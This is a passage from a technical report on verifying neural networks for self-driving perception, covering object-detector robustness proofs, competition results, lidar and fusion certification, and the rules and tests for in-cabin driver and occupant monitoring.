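| Patch | Every value in a small area | A sticker or a small obstacle | Changes outside the patch |

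Images from a car on a bumpy road at dusk combine several of these changes. Separate certificates for brightness and rotation do not cover an image that is both darker and tilted, because that image lies in neither set. A joint proof has to let brightness and rotation vary together, and the work grows quickly with each added change. If the range of each of three changes must be split into 20 pieces for a tight bound, the combined set requires 20³, or 8,000, pieces.

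Engineers can reduce this work by limiting each range to what the car will encounter. The studies above mostly used round numbers, such as 5 degrees or 1 metre. A manufacturer could instead measure how far the camera mount bends on rough roads, and take the range of fog from the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. If the mount never bends by more than half a degree, a proof for 5 degrees is unnecessary, and failing to find one is no reason to reject the network.

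## What has been proved about road signs, objects and sensor fusion

Besides choosing a perturbation set, the engineer must state what the network has to get right on every image in it, which depends on the task. For a sign classifier, the margins defined earlier are enough. An object detector must find each object, mark its position with a rectangle called a bounding box, and name its class. No detector places its boxes perfectly, so the property must include a minimum acceptable fit.

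### When a box counts as correct

The standard measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the predicted box with the true one:

```
IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them
```

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Researchers often count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

A detector also gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes whose score is too low. For an object with true box g, a perturbation set S(x0), a confidence threshold c and an IoU threshold τ, the property is

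```
for every x in S(x0), the detector returns at least one box b with
class(b) = class(g),   confidence(b) ≥ c   and   IoU(b, g) ≥ τ
```

This rules out a missed or mislabelled object, but it allows any number of extra boxes, including a phantom pedestrian that makes the car brake. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a separate property for phantom objects, which requires every predicted box to match a real object.

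A detector that combines camera and lidar data must still detect an object when the data from both sensors vary. Its bounding boxes are often three-dimensional, and those are measured by volume instead of area.

### Bounding the overlap

Bound propagation gives a range for each edge of the predicted box, and the verifier has to convert these ranges into a lower bound on the IoU. Suppose that a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and that each predicted edge can lie up to 5 pixels to either side of the true edge. The simplest method bounds the two areas separately:

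```
smallest intersection:   90 × 190 = 17,100    (every edge moves inwards)
largest union:          110 × 210 = 23,100    (every edge moves outwards)

lower bound on IoU:  17,100 / 23,100 = 0.74
```

No real box can reach 0.74, because the same edge would have to move inwards and outwards at once. To find the true minimum, consider one edge at a time. Moving it outwards from its correct position enlarges the union and leaves the intersection unchanged. Moving it inwards shrinks the intersection by a larger proportion than the union. The IoU therefore falls in both directions, and the worst case has every edge at one end of its range. With four edges there are only 16 combinations to check, including these:

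```
all edges inwards:       17,100 / 20,000 = 0.855
all edges outwards:      20,000 / 23,100 = 0.866
whole box shifted
right and down:          18,525 / 21,475 = 0.863
```

The true minimum is 0.855. Both methods prove the property at a threshold of 0.5, but only the exact calculation proves it at 0.8. In 2024, Noémie Cohen, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues published a verifier that bounds the IoU as a whole. It gave better results than the simple method on handwritten digits and on runways seen from a landing aircraft.

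The same error in pixels lowers the IoU much more for distant objects. If the pedestrian's box measures 20 by 40 pixels, moving each edge inwards by 5 pixels reduces the IoU to 300/800, or 0.375, which counts as a missed detection. A proof for a nearby pedestrian is therefore a poor guide to how the detector handles a distant one.

### Proofs for detectors with one object

Elboher and colleagues, whose first author also led the Airbus classifier study described earlier, adapted the verifier α,β-CROWN to object detection. Most verifiers cannot handle the division in the IoU formula, so the researchers replaced the condition IoU > τ with an equivalent one. If I is the area of the intersection and U the area of the union, the condition holds exactly when

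```
z = I − τ·U > 0
```

Layers added to the end of the network compute I, U and z, so the verifier can bound z like any other output. For the 100 by 200 pixel box and τ = 0.8, the worst case gives z = 17,100 − 0.8 × 20,000 = 1,100, which is positive, so the property holds.

To show that the object also keeps its class, the program runs two verifications, one for z and one for the class scores. The detector is safe if both succeed and unsafe if either finds a counterexample. If the time limit expires first, the program doubles it and tries again. An improved version begins with attacks and fast approximate bounds, which settle the easy cases with little computation.

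The researchers trained three small detectors, each with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones. The detector for German traffic signs takes images of 64 by 64 pixels and has about two million parameters. It names the correct sign 83.2% of the time, and its average IoU is 0.73. A runway detector that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 17 million parameters, but its average IoU is only 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, many of its boxes probably fail even on unaltered images.

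The guarantees are deterministic, and Elboher and colleagues report that their method resolved significantly more cases than verification with interval bounds. However, every image contains exactly one object, and the networks always return exactly one box, so they cannot indicate that a road is empty. The study also omits the post-processing that removes duplicate boxes in multi-object detection, a step that can itself cause an object to be missed.

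### Road perception in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition compares tools most directly. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, which are collections of problems called instances. Each instance is one network with one property and one time limit. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

Four of the 2026 benchmarks concern a car's perception on the road. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on each.

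| Benchmark | What varies | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign classification | Every pixel of a 30×30, 48×48 or 64×64 colour image | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | A 52×52 colour image | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Distance to an obstacle | Five numbers that control a generated image | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CCTSDB sign detection | Two numbers | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |

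The sign classifiers are binarized networks, which restrict weights, internal values or both to +1 and −1. Such networks are attractive for cars because they save memory and energy. These classifiers have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, and the best classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly. On Chinese signs of the same types, its accuracy falls to 81.5%.

The benchmark uses three random test images for each of three networks, with a maximum change per pixel value of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. The 45 instances therefore come from only nine images. Each image can account for at most five of the 36 refutations, so at least eight of the nine images have a counterexample at some perturbation size. No tool proved robustness for any image, even at the smallest size.

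Binarized networks are hard to verify because their values jump from −1 to +1, with no useful slope. Linear bounds are therefore loose, and gradients are of little use in attacks. That may explain why the runner-up, Vibecheck, refuted only 22 instances and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, only one. A network can thus look safer than it is because a tool is poor at attacking it.

The object detector gave a much better result. YOLO, short for "you only look once", is a widely used family of detectors that predict all their boxes in a single pass. The competition's version divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. It is based on YOLOv2, but its developers replaced most of that network with a much smaller one and used adversarial training. The property requires that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence.

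α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 instances, and no tool found a counterexample in any of them. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting the problem into cases, proved only eight. Part of this difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but it suggests that case splitting matters a great deal for detectors.

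The obstacle benchmark uses the road generator described in the previous section. α,β-CROWN found that the estimated distance left its permitted range in 12 of the 21 instances. The benchmark's networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier could handle them because only five inputs vary.

The CCTSDB networks come from a benchmark for Chinese traffic sign detection. Only two inputs vary, and four tools solved every instance. The organisers have not yet published a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear what the two inputs represent. Without that information, the 11 proofs cannot support a claim about a real sign.

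### Why these percentages are not safety rates

The competition scores tools by how many questions they answer, and a refutation counts as much as a proof. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, so α,β-CROWN got a full score for traffic signs without proving a single one robust. For the same reason, the YOLO result does not mean that the detector is 92% safe.

The percentages also depend on which instances are selected. Organisers often remove easy cases because they want problems that separate good tools from bad ones. For one 2026 benchmark, its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers, and the tool settled 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. He then chose 60 problems for the competition, deliberately including a large share of slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of these (63%), although it also had less time for each.

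Even without this selection, the percentage would depend on the size of the perturbation set. The competition includes classifiers trained on MetaRoom, the indoor dataset used for the camera-motion guarantees discussed earlier. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 instances in this benchmark, but the typical camera movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera vibrates in a moving car.

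Some answers were also wrong. On the competition's main track, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 answers that counted as correct and one wrong answer, on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers. That benchmark contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find.

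Vibecheck had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. This is encouraging, but the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns points. On the obstacle benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, even though it relies on sampling and its developer says its "proved" answers are unsound. It also gave two wrong answers on that benchmark.

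A benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, has a similar weakness. Its creators removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

The organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would be very useful to a manufacturer because an assessor would no longer have to trust a large verifier that changes often.

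Rounding also makes it harder to resolve disagreements between tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, which effectively enlarged the perturbation set. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the slightly larger version, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the set. If its output satisfies the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

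### Full-size detectors and statistical guarantees

Detectors used in practice are far larger than those in the competition. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) studied eight unmodified detectors from four generations, YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 640-by-640-pixel images. They estimate that deterministic bound propagation on such networks could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

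A linear bound can require a coefficient for every combination of neuron and input value. A colour image of this size has 1,228,800 values, so a layer with a million neurons would need about 1.2 trillion coefficients, or 4,900 gigabytes at four bytes each. Early convolutional layers need fewer because each neuron depends on only a small part of the image, but this advantage shrinks in deeper layers. Interval arithmetic uses very little memory, but its bounds would almost certainly be too loose for networks this deep.

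Liu and colleagues settled for a statistical guarantee. They add random noise to the image many times and determine a region that contains nearly all of the detector's outputs:

1. Run the detector on 30,000 noisy copies and record the largest change in each output value. These changes give the region its shape.
2. Run it on 5,000 new copies, and scale the whole region by a single factor so that it just contains all of their outputs.

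The second step adjusts only one number, so it needs surprisingly few samples. Let α be the share of noisy images whose output may fall outside the region, and β the chance that misleading samples produce a region that is too small. The required number of samples is

```
N ≥ (2/α) · (ln(1/β) + ln(2/α)) + 2
```

For α = β = 0.0099, the formula gives about 2,010. It does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, so the method works on full-size detectors.

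The researchers then verify the detector's final stage, non-maximum suppression, which other formal studies had left out. A detector usually predicts several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest confidence and removes others of the same class that overlap it too much. This normally leaves one box per object, but it can also discard the only good box.

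For example, suppose box A fits a pedestrian well, with an IoU of 0.8, and box B fits badly, with an IoU of 0.4. If the two boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.5 and noise raises B's confidence above A's, the program keeps B and removes A. If a detection must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the pedestrian to count, the detector has missed the pedestrian. The competition's YOLO property does not rule this out, because it concerns the boxes before suppression.

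Liu and colleagues therefore look for a box that has the right class, position and confidence throughout the region, and that no badly placed box can suppress. An optimisation program checks both conditions exactly. If either fails for some output, the researchers use 2,000 further samples to estimate whether the detector can come close to producing that output. If the samples suggest it cannot, they remove that part of the region and repeat the check.

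With 37,000 samples and one such repetition, the method gives 98% confidence that the detector loses the object in at most 2% of noisy images. A more conventional sampling method would need over 11 million samples for the same guarantee.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on more than 520 objects in 100 everyday photographs. Each pixel value could change by up to one or two steps out of 255. They then drew a million new noisy images to check the results. For every detector, at least 98.6% of the certified detections survived all of them. The few that failed are consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 20,000 failures in a million images. The method did not certify 2.7% to 14.8% of the detections that survived.

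The method is useful for assessing sensor noise because it works on the unmodified detector, whereas randomized smoothing would replace the detector with a vote. But a 2% failure rate per image is high for a car, unless the failures are isolated and the car can rely on neighbouring frames. The guarantee also covers only random noise. A gradient attack produced IoU values that differed from the certified lower bounds by 0.39 to 0.53 on average, so these bounds are poor estimates of the IoU on the worst image in the set.

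The researchers limited the perturbations to two steps because the detectors were so fragile under larger noise that a handful of random samples was enough to find failures. A better verification method would not solve this problem, because the detectors would have to become more robust.

### Lidar

Lidar produces a point cloud instead of an image. An attacker can add false points with a laser, and rain or a dark surface can remove real ones. The relevant perturbation sets therefore limit how many points change or how far an object rotates, rather than how much each pixel changes.

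PointGuard, which Hongbin Liu, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong published in 2021, protects a classifier of point clouds against changed points. It classifies many small random selections of points and takes a majority vote. Suppose that a cloud has 1,000 points, each selection contains 16, and an attacker changes 20 points. The probability that a selection avoids all the changed points is

```
(980/1000) · (979/999) · … · (965/985) ≈ 0.72
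```

The attacker can therefore influence at most 28% of the votes. If the correct class had more than 78% before the attack, it keeps more than 50% and wins, even if all the affected votes switch from it to a single rival. As in randomized smoothing, the guarantee is statistical.

3DCertify, which Tobias Lorenz and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives deterministic guarantees for movements of the whole object. It computes linear bounds on each point's possible position and passes these bounds through the network. Lorenz's team certified 95.7% of their test objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. In 2022, Wenda Chu, Linyi Li and Bo Li used randomized smoothing designed for specific transformations to raise the certified share from 20.3% to 83.8% for twists of up to 20 degrees.

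These results look much stronger than those for camera images, partly because the task is easier. The methods classify separate, complete objects from computer models, such as a chair or an aeroplane. A car's lidar captures only the side of an object that faces it and may record just a few points from a distant pedestrian, which the system must separate from the road before classifying them.

### Combining camera and lidar

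Zijian Huang and colleagues presented COMMIT in 2024 as the first certification method for detectors that combine several sensors. It uses randomized smoothing and covers rotation and shifting, which change the camera image and the point cloud together. Separate certificates for the image and the point cloud would not cover this combined change, as with brightness and rotation.

COMMIT adds a different amount of noise to each sensor's data, because pixel brightness and distance in metres have different scales. If a movement changes the camera data by a length d₁ and the lidar data by d₂, and the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then the size of the combined change, measured in units of noise, is

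```
s = √( (d₁/σ₁)² + (d₂/σ₂)² )
```

For a numerical output such as the detector's confidence, smoothing can use the median over many noisy copies. A change of size s can lower the median no further than the value originally at percentile Φ(−s), where Φ is the normal distribution function from the earlier smoothing formula. If d₁/σ₁ = 0.4 and d₂/σ₂ = 0.3, then s = 0.5 and Φ(−0.5) is about 31%. So if 69% of the original noisy copies had a confidence above 0.62, the median confidence after the change is at least 0.62. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the IoU.

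Turning a vehicle by several degrees usually changes the sensor data by far more than such a certificate allows. COMMIT therefore divides the range of movement into small intervals and certifies each one around a sample position. This requires an upper bound on how much the sensor data can change within each interval.

The experiments tested several detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Certified results were up to 48.39% higher for detectors that used both lidar and a camera than for those that used only one. This supports the common view that fusion improves robustness, but 48.39% was the largest difference, so the typical benefit was smaller. The guarantee is statistical, applies only to the smoothed detector, and depends on CARLA's model of the sensors. Real lidar and cameras have timing errors and can shift relative to each other, and a certificate for moving objects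 does not cover these faults.

### The gap to production networks

The studies show a clear trade-off between the strength of the guarantee and the size of the problem.

| Work | Input | Network | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, sign detector | 64×64 image, one object | About 2 million parameters, unmodified in use | Deterministic |
| Competition's reduced YOLO | 52×52 image | Small replacement for most of YOLOv2 | Deterministic, before duplicate removal |
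| Liu and colleagues | 640×640 image | Full YOLOv3 to YOLO11 | Statistical, for random noise |
| COMMIT | Simulated camera and lidar data | Large fusion detectors with added smoothing | Statistical, for the smoothed detector |

Resolution accounts for much of the gap. The reduced YOLO network takes a 52 by 52 colour image, or 8,112 input values. A 640 by 640 colour image has about 150 times as many. Some cars now have eight-megapixel front cameras, whose images contain 24 million colour values, nearly 3,000 times as many as the reduced network takes. Engineers usually shrink or crop these images before detection, but shrinking them to 52 by 52 pixels would erase distant pedestrians.

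Even a network with many parameters can be verified if the perturbation set is small enough. The competition includes VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, but in some of them only a single pixel could change. Small perturbation sets are also why the obstacle benchmark could include networks with 68 million parameters.

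Transformers, a newer architecture used in many driving systems, add further difficulties. They repeatedly multiply internal values by one another to decide which parts of an image are relevant, and bounds on such products are usually looser than bounds on ReLUs. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their creators simplified them to make verification possible. α,β-CROWN still settled only 123 of the 200 instances, on images of 32 by 32 pixels whose pixel values could change by at most one step out of 255.

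High resolution makes finding errors only somewhat harder, but it makes ruling them out much harder. Another 2026 benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, has about 1.2 million input values, roughly as many as a 640 by 640 colour image. Four tools found counterexamples in all six instances, since an attack only has to run the network and follow its gradients. A manufacturer can already use verification tools to search a production detector for failures. For deterministic proofs, it has to consider only input changes that a few numbers can describe, such as the amount of haze or the camera angle, or verify a smaller network that performs a narrower task.

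## What cabin monitors must detect and how they fail

A cabin camera always films the same seats, whereas a road camera must work on every street in its operating area. But the people in those seats differ in age, size, clothing and behaviour. How much an error matters depends on what the car does with the monitor's output.

| Task | Common sensors | Output | Action | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
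|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Infrared camera facing the driver | Where the driver is looking, and for how long | Warning, earlier emergency braking | A distracted driver gets no warning | Irritation, and a driver who turns the warnings off |
| Drowsiness and sleep | Camera, steering and lane position | Sleepiness level or eye closure | Warning, and a controlled stop in the worst case | The driver falls asleep at speed | An unnecessary stop in traffic |
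| Readiness to take over | Camera, steering wheel sensor | Expected response to a takeover request | Earlier alert, or a stop instead of a handover | The car hands over to someone who cannot respond | Unnecessary alerts and stops |
| Seat occupancy | Seat pressure sensor, radar, camera | Which seats are taken | Belt reminder, passenger count for rescuers | An unbelted passenger goes unnoticed | A reminder for a shopping bag |
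| Belt use | Buckle switch, camera | Whether the belt is on and correctly worn | Warning | Serious injury in a crash | Irritation |
| Size and posture | Seat pressure sensor, camera | Adult or child, and distance from the airbag | Airbag on, off or adapted | An airbag injures a child | An adult has no airbag |
| Child left behind | Radar, camera | A living child in a parked car | Alarm, cooling, unlocking or a call for help | Death from heatstroke | An alarm that people learn to ignore |
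| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Cameras, buckle and door sensors | Ill, unbelted or still aboard | Call to the passenger, a stop or an ambulance | A sick passenger gets no help | An ambulance crew wakes a sleeping passenger |

For most of these tasks, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. But either error in the airbag decision can kill, so the system cannot default to a cautious answer when it is unsure.

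Readiness to take over is the hardest output to define, since a driver can look at the road without following the traffic. SafeSCAD, a research project described on a University of Toronto page, combined an eye-tracking camera with wearable heart rate and skin conductance sensors, which few drivers would wear on every trip. A neural network predicted how the driver would take over, and a controller used the prediction to choose light, sound or vibration alerts. The researchers generated a range of controllers that balance the risk from an inattentive driver against the nuisance of the alerts, but someone still has to choose one.

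### EU rules on distraction and drowsiness

A preparatory study for the European Commission cites evidence that activities that take the driver's eyes off the road, such as texting, are the most dangerous distractions. EU law requires cars, vans, lorries and buses to warn drivers about them. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, the requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026.

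The technical requirements, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), concern a zone roughly 30 degrees or more below the driver's eye level that includes the driver's lap and much of the dashboard. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who has looked into this zone for 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 126 metres. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers can add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions they declare in advance.

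By default, the zone excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The rule therefore does not require a warning for a driver who holds a phone up against the windscreen or turns round to a child in the back. Drivers can switch the warnings off, but the system must turn them back on the next time the car starts.

The authorities' spot checks require only one test driver, with no glasses, hat, mask or beard, unless the manufacturer agrees to a harder test. The checks therefore show whether the system works on an unobstructed face but provide little evidence about other drivers.

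An earlier rule, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../...* (2021), covers drowsiness using the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The system must warn the driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. It has to work between 65 and 130 km/h. Manufacturers must analyse how the car is being driven, for example whether the driver has gone from small steering corrections to large, sudden ones, but using a camera is optional.

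Manufacturers validate the system on at least ten people who become drowsy in a simulator or on the road. Participants rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes, and a warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is at least 7. These ratings are a rough reference, because sleepy people may judge themselves poorly and their sleepiness can change a lot in five minutes. Ten people is also a very small sample. A system that misses one drowsy driver in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

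Similar rules are spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 183 on distraction warnings, which is based on the EU text (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025). A GlobalAutoRegs report on the same session also mentions a draft Regulation No. 182 on drowsiness.

These rules are stricter than older ones for driver assistance, which only required checking whether the driver was holding the steering wheel. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* criticises the older approach and explains that, under UN Regulation No. 79, the first visual warning could come as late as 15 seconds after the driver let go, and the audible one as late as 30. A driver can also hold the wheel while reading a phone.

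### How Euro NCAP tests driver monitors

Euro NCAP awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe. Its tests are voluntary, but a poor rating can hurt sales, so manufacturers often design for them. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring and sets these limits:

| Driver's state | When the system should recognise it |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
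| Repeated short distraction | 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds, or an equivalent method |
| Drowsiness | Level 8 on the Karolinska scale at the latest |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no return of gaze within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

The tests distinguish "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A camera can detect an owl movement from the head's pose even if it cannot see the pupils. For each type of movement, the system earns the distraction points only if it covers every listed target, such as the passenger footwell and the central screen. Unlike the EU rule, the tests include the side windows and a phone held up in the driver's view of the road.

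A warning alone earns part of the points. To earn the rest, the car must adapt its safety systems to the driver's state, for instance by triggering a collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier for an inattentive driver. At 80 km/h, the car travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must stop or slow to below 10 km/h while keeping its lane and distance. A false alarm at this stage could leave a healthy driver stopped on a motorway.

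The manufacturer submits a dossier with its own evidence, and laboratories then check parts of it. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires laboratories to pick at least half of the claimed gaze targets at random for the warning tests, excluding driving-related ones such as mirrors. The test driver wears one accessory, chosen at random from a baseball cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses and a face mask. Warnings for a long distraction or closed eyes may deviate from the required time by up to 0.2 seconds.

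The checks take place in dry weather, and the car does not drive towards or away from direct sun. This makes the results easier to repeat but excludes low sun, which gives off enough infrared light to overwhelm a camera that relies on its own infrared lamps. For such conditions, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the dossier.

### What the recommended detection rates allow

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) recommends detection rates and limits on false alerts, but states that they are indicative and not pass criteria. The last column below gives the driving time without a false alert needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alert rate is below the limit. I calculated these times using the rule of three.

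| Alert | Recommended detection rate | False alerts per hour | Hours needed without a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 60% or 80%, depending on the target | 0.05 | 60 |
| Short distraction or phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 6 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 300 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The guidance suggests measuring false alerts over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving. That is enough for distraction and drowsiness but far too little for sleeping or unresponsive drivers, where a false alert can have the worst consequences. A manufacturer would need recordings from many more cars to support claims about false-alert rates for those two states.

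A system that meets the recommended rate for sleep may still miss six out of ten cases, and most of its alerts could be false. If a driver falls asleep once in 1,000 hours, a system operating at the recommended rates would give an average of 0.4 correct sleep alerts and 5 false ones in that time, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. Waking a sleeping driver still justifies an occasional unnecessary chime, but drivers may start to ignore the chime.

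Euro NCAP also checks for excessive alerts. Its test drivers record irrelevant warnings on public roads, and it may withhold points if drivers are likely to find the system unacceptable.

The recommended detection rates are averages, so they can hide a failure for one group. The guidance suggests two test subjects for each of three pairs of skin types. If a system detects 95% of distractions in the four lighter-skinned subjects but only 50% in the two darkest-skinned, the average is 80%. The guidance also suggests no subjects under 18 and only two over 55, although the protocol covers drivers from about 16 to 80.

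### Sunglasses, faces and camera positions

A driver-facing camera usually uses near-infrared light, so it can capture the face at night without dazzling anyone. It can capture the eyes through sunglasses if the lenses let enough infrared through, and lenses that look dark to a person may be almost clear in infrared. Euro NCAP therefore specifies sunglasses by their transmission at the camera's wavelength. Clear lenses can also obscure the pupils with bright reflections of the car's infrared lamps.

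The protocol requires the monitor to work with lenses that transmit more than 70% of this light, with face masks, with beards and in light from 1 to 100,000 lux. If the driver wears lenses that transmit less than 15%, a hat, heavy eyelash make-up or a fringe over the eyes, the monitor may stop working as long as it informs the driver within ten seconds. The same exception applies to a hand at the top of the steering wheel, which can block a camera behind the wheel but not one near the mirror. This is a sensible compromise because a driver who knows the monitor is off is safer than one who relies on it without knowing. But a car can earn full points and still not monitor a driver who wears dark glasses every day. The list does not mention headscarves or turbans.

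The protocol also covers eyes that open between 6 and 12 millimetres. A system that uses the same eye-closure threshold for everyone can misclassify drivers with narrow eyes as sleepy. In 2022, the Chinese car reviewer Chang Yan complained that an XPeng car had repeatedly classified him as asleep at the wheel because his eyes are small. We can't tell from one complaint how common the error is, but it shows why tests need to include a range of faces.

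The best-known figures on skin tone come from a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These numbers do not carry over directly to driver monitors, because the programs used visible light and skin tones differ less in the near-infrared light that driver monitors use. They do show that good average accuracy can hide a large gap between groups.

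Moving a monitor to a new car model can cause errors too. The camera may be behind the steering wheel in one model and beside the mirror in another, so the same face appears at a different angle and distance. The dossier includes a question about which other models share the system, but test results from one model are weak evidence for another unless the camera and cabin geometry are nearly the same.

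Independent tests have found large differences between cars on sale. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial driving automation systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings also covered things such as how warnings escalate and whether the car changes lanes by itself, so they are not camera error rates. In 2022 the American Automobile Association compared four cars and found that the two with driver-facing cameras warned inattentive drivers sooner than the two that monitored the steering wheel. Testers were able to evade both kinds of monitor for a while.

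### Seats, belts and airbags

A buckle switch cannot detect whether a belt crosses the body. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) therefore awards up to five points to systems that detect three kinds of misuse: a buckled belt with nobody inside it, a belt entirely behind the back, and a belt with only the diagonal part behind the back. The system must react within 30 seconds. For now, the test covers only the driver's seat and uses snug-fitting clothing, so it does not show whether a camera can find the belt under an open winter coat.

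A car can earn up to five more points for detecting seat occupancy, in proportion to the share of rear seats that can detect an adult and trigger a belt reminder. It can earn another five for including the number of occupants in its automatic emergency call, so that rescuers know how many people to look for. To earn all five, it has to count adults, belted or unbelted, and children in child seats.

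An automatic airbag system must turn the front passenger airbag off for any rear-facing child seat and on for any adult at least as large as a very small (5th-percentile) woman. It must react within ten seconds of a change of occupant. For passengers between these two cases, the manufacturer must propose a strategy. An automatic system earns four points and a manual switch only one, although a switch avoids classification errors if the driver remembers to use it.

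Posture also matters because an airbag inflates with great force. The system should detect when an adult passenger's head is within 20 centimetres of the dashboard or their feet are on it. It can then warn the people in the car or adapt the restraints. The warning can take up to 30 seconds, which is soon enough for a passenger who travels with their feet up but too late for one who leans forward just before a crash. The testers use real people in normal clothing and avoid what the protocol calls unrealistic and complex edge cases.

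### A child left in a parked car

In the United States, an average of about 37 children die of heatstroke in vehicles each year. If somebody opened a rear door before the trip, some cars show a reminder to check the back seat. Euro NCAP gives no points for this reminder. To earn points, a system has to sense the child directly, for example from breathing or heartbeat, and cover children up to six years old.

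The hardest case is a sleeping newborn in a rear-facing seat, under a blanket and behind a sunshade. Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) specifies that the newborn takes 30 breaths a minute and does not move its head or limbs. A camera might capture only cloth, whereas radar can pass through the cloth and measure small chest movements. The first warning must come within 15 seconds of locking the car. In that time the newborn takes only seven or eight breaths, and a six-year-old breathing 18 times a minute takes four or five.

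If the child is still there after this warning, a stronger one must start within 90 seconds and repeat at least every minute for 20 minutes. For full points, the car must also act within ten minutes of locking by cooling the cabin, unlocking the doors or contacting someone who can help. If a child climbs into an unlocked car, the first warning may take up to ten minutes.

The laboratory tests whether the alarm goes off when it should, but the procedure doesn't include a test of an empty car, so a system that sounded every time the driver locked the doors would pass the sensing tests. Customers would be unlikely to accept such a system, but one that mistakes a dog or a swaying toy for a child once a month could reach the market. Manufacturers do have to describe how interference such as sunlight and radio waves affects the sensor.

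### Rules in the United States

US federal Standard No. 208 has long regulated the front passenger airbag. The airbag must switch off for small children or inflate gently enough not to hurt them, and it must still protect a small woman. To certify compliance, manufacturers may use real people instead of dummies in some of the switching tests. In January 2025, NHTSA issued a rule that adds seat belt warnings for the rear seats.

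Congress went further in its 2021 infrastructure law, which ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA missed the law's November 2024 deadline. One reason for caution is that Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so an error rate of one in a million would stop hundreds of sober drivers daily.

The same law calls for an alert that reminds drivers to check the rear seats after they switch off the engine, but it does not require the car to detect a child.

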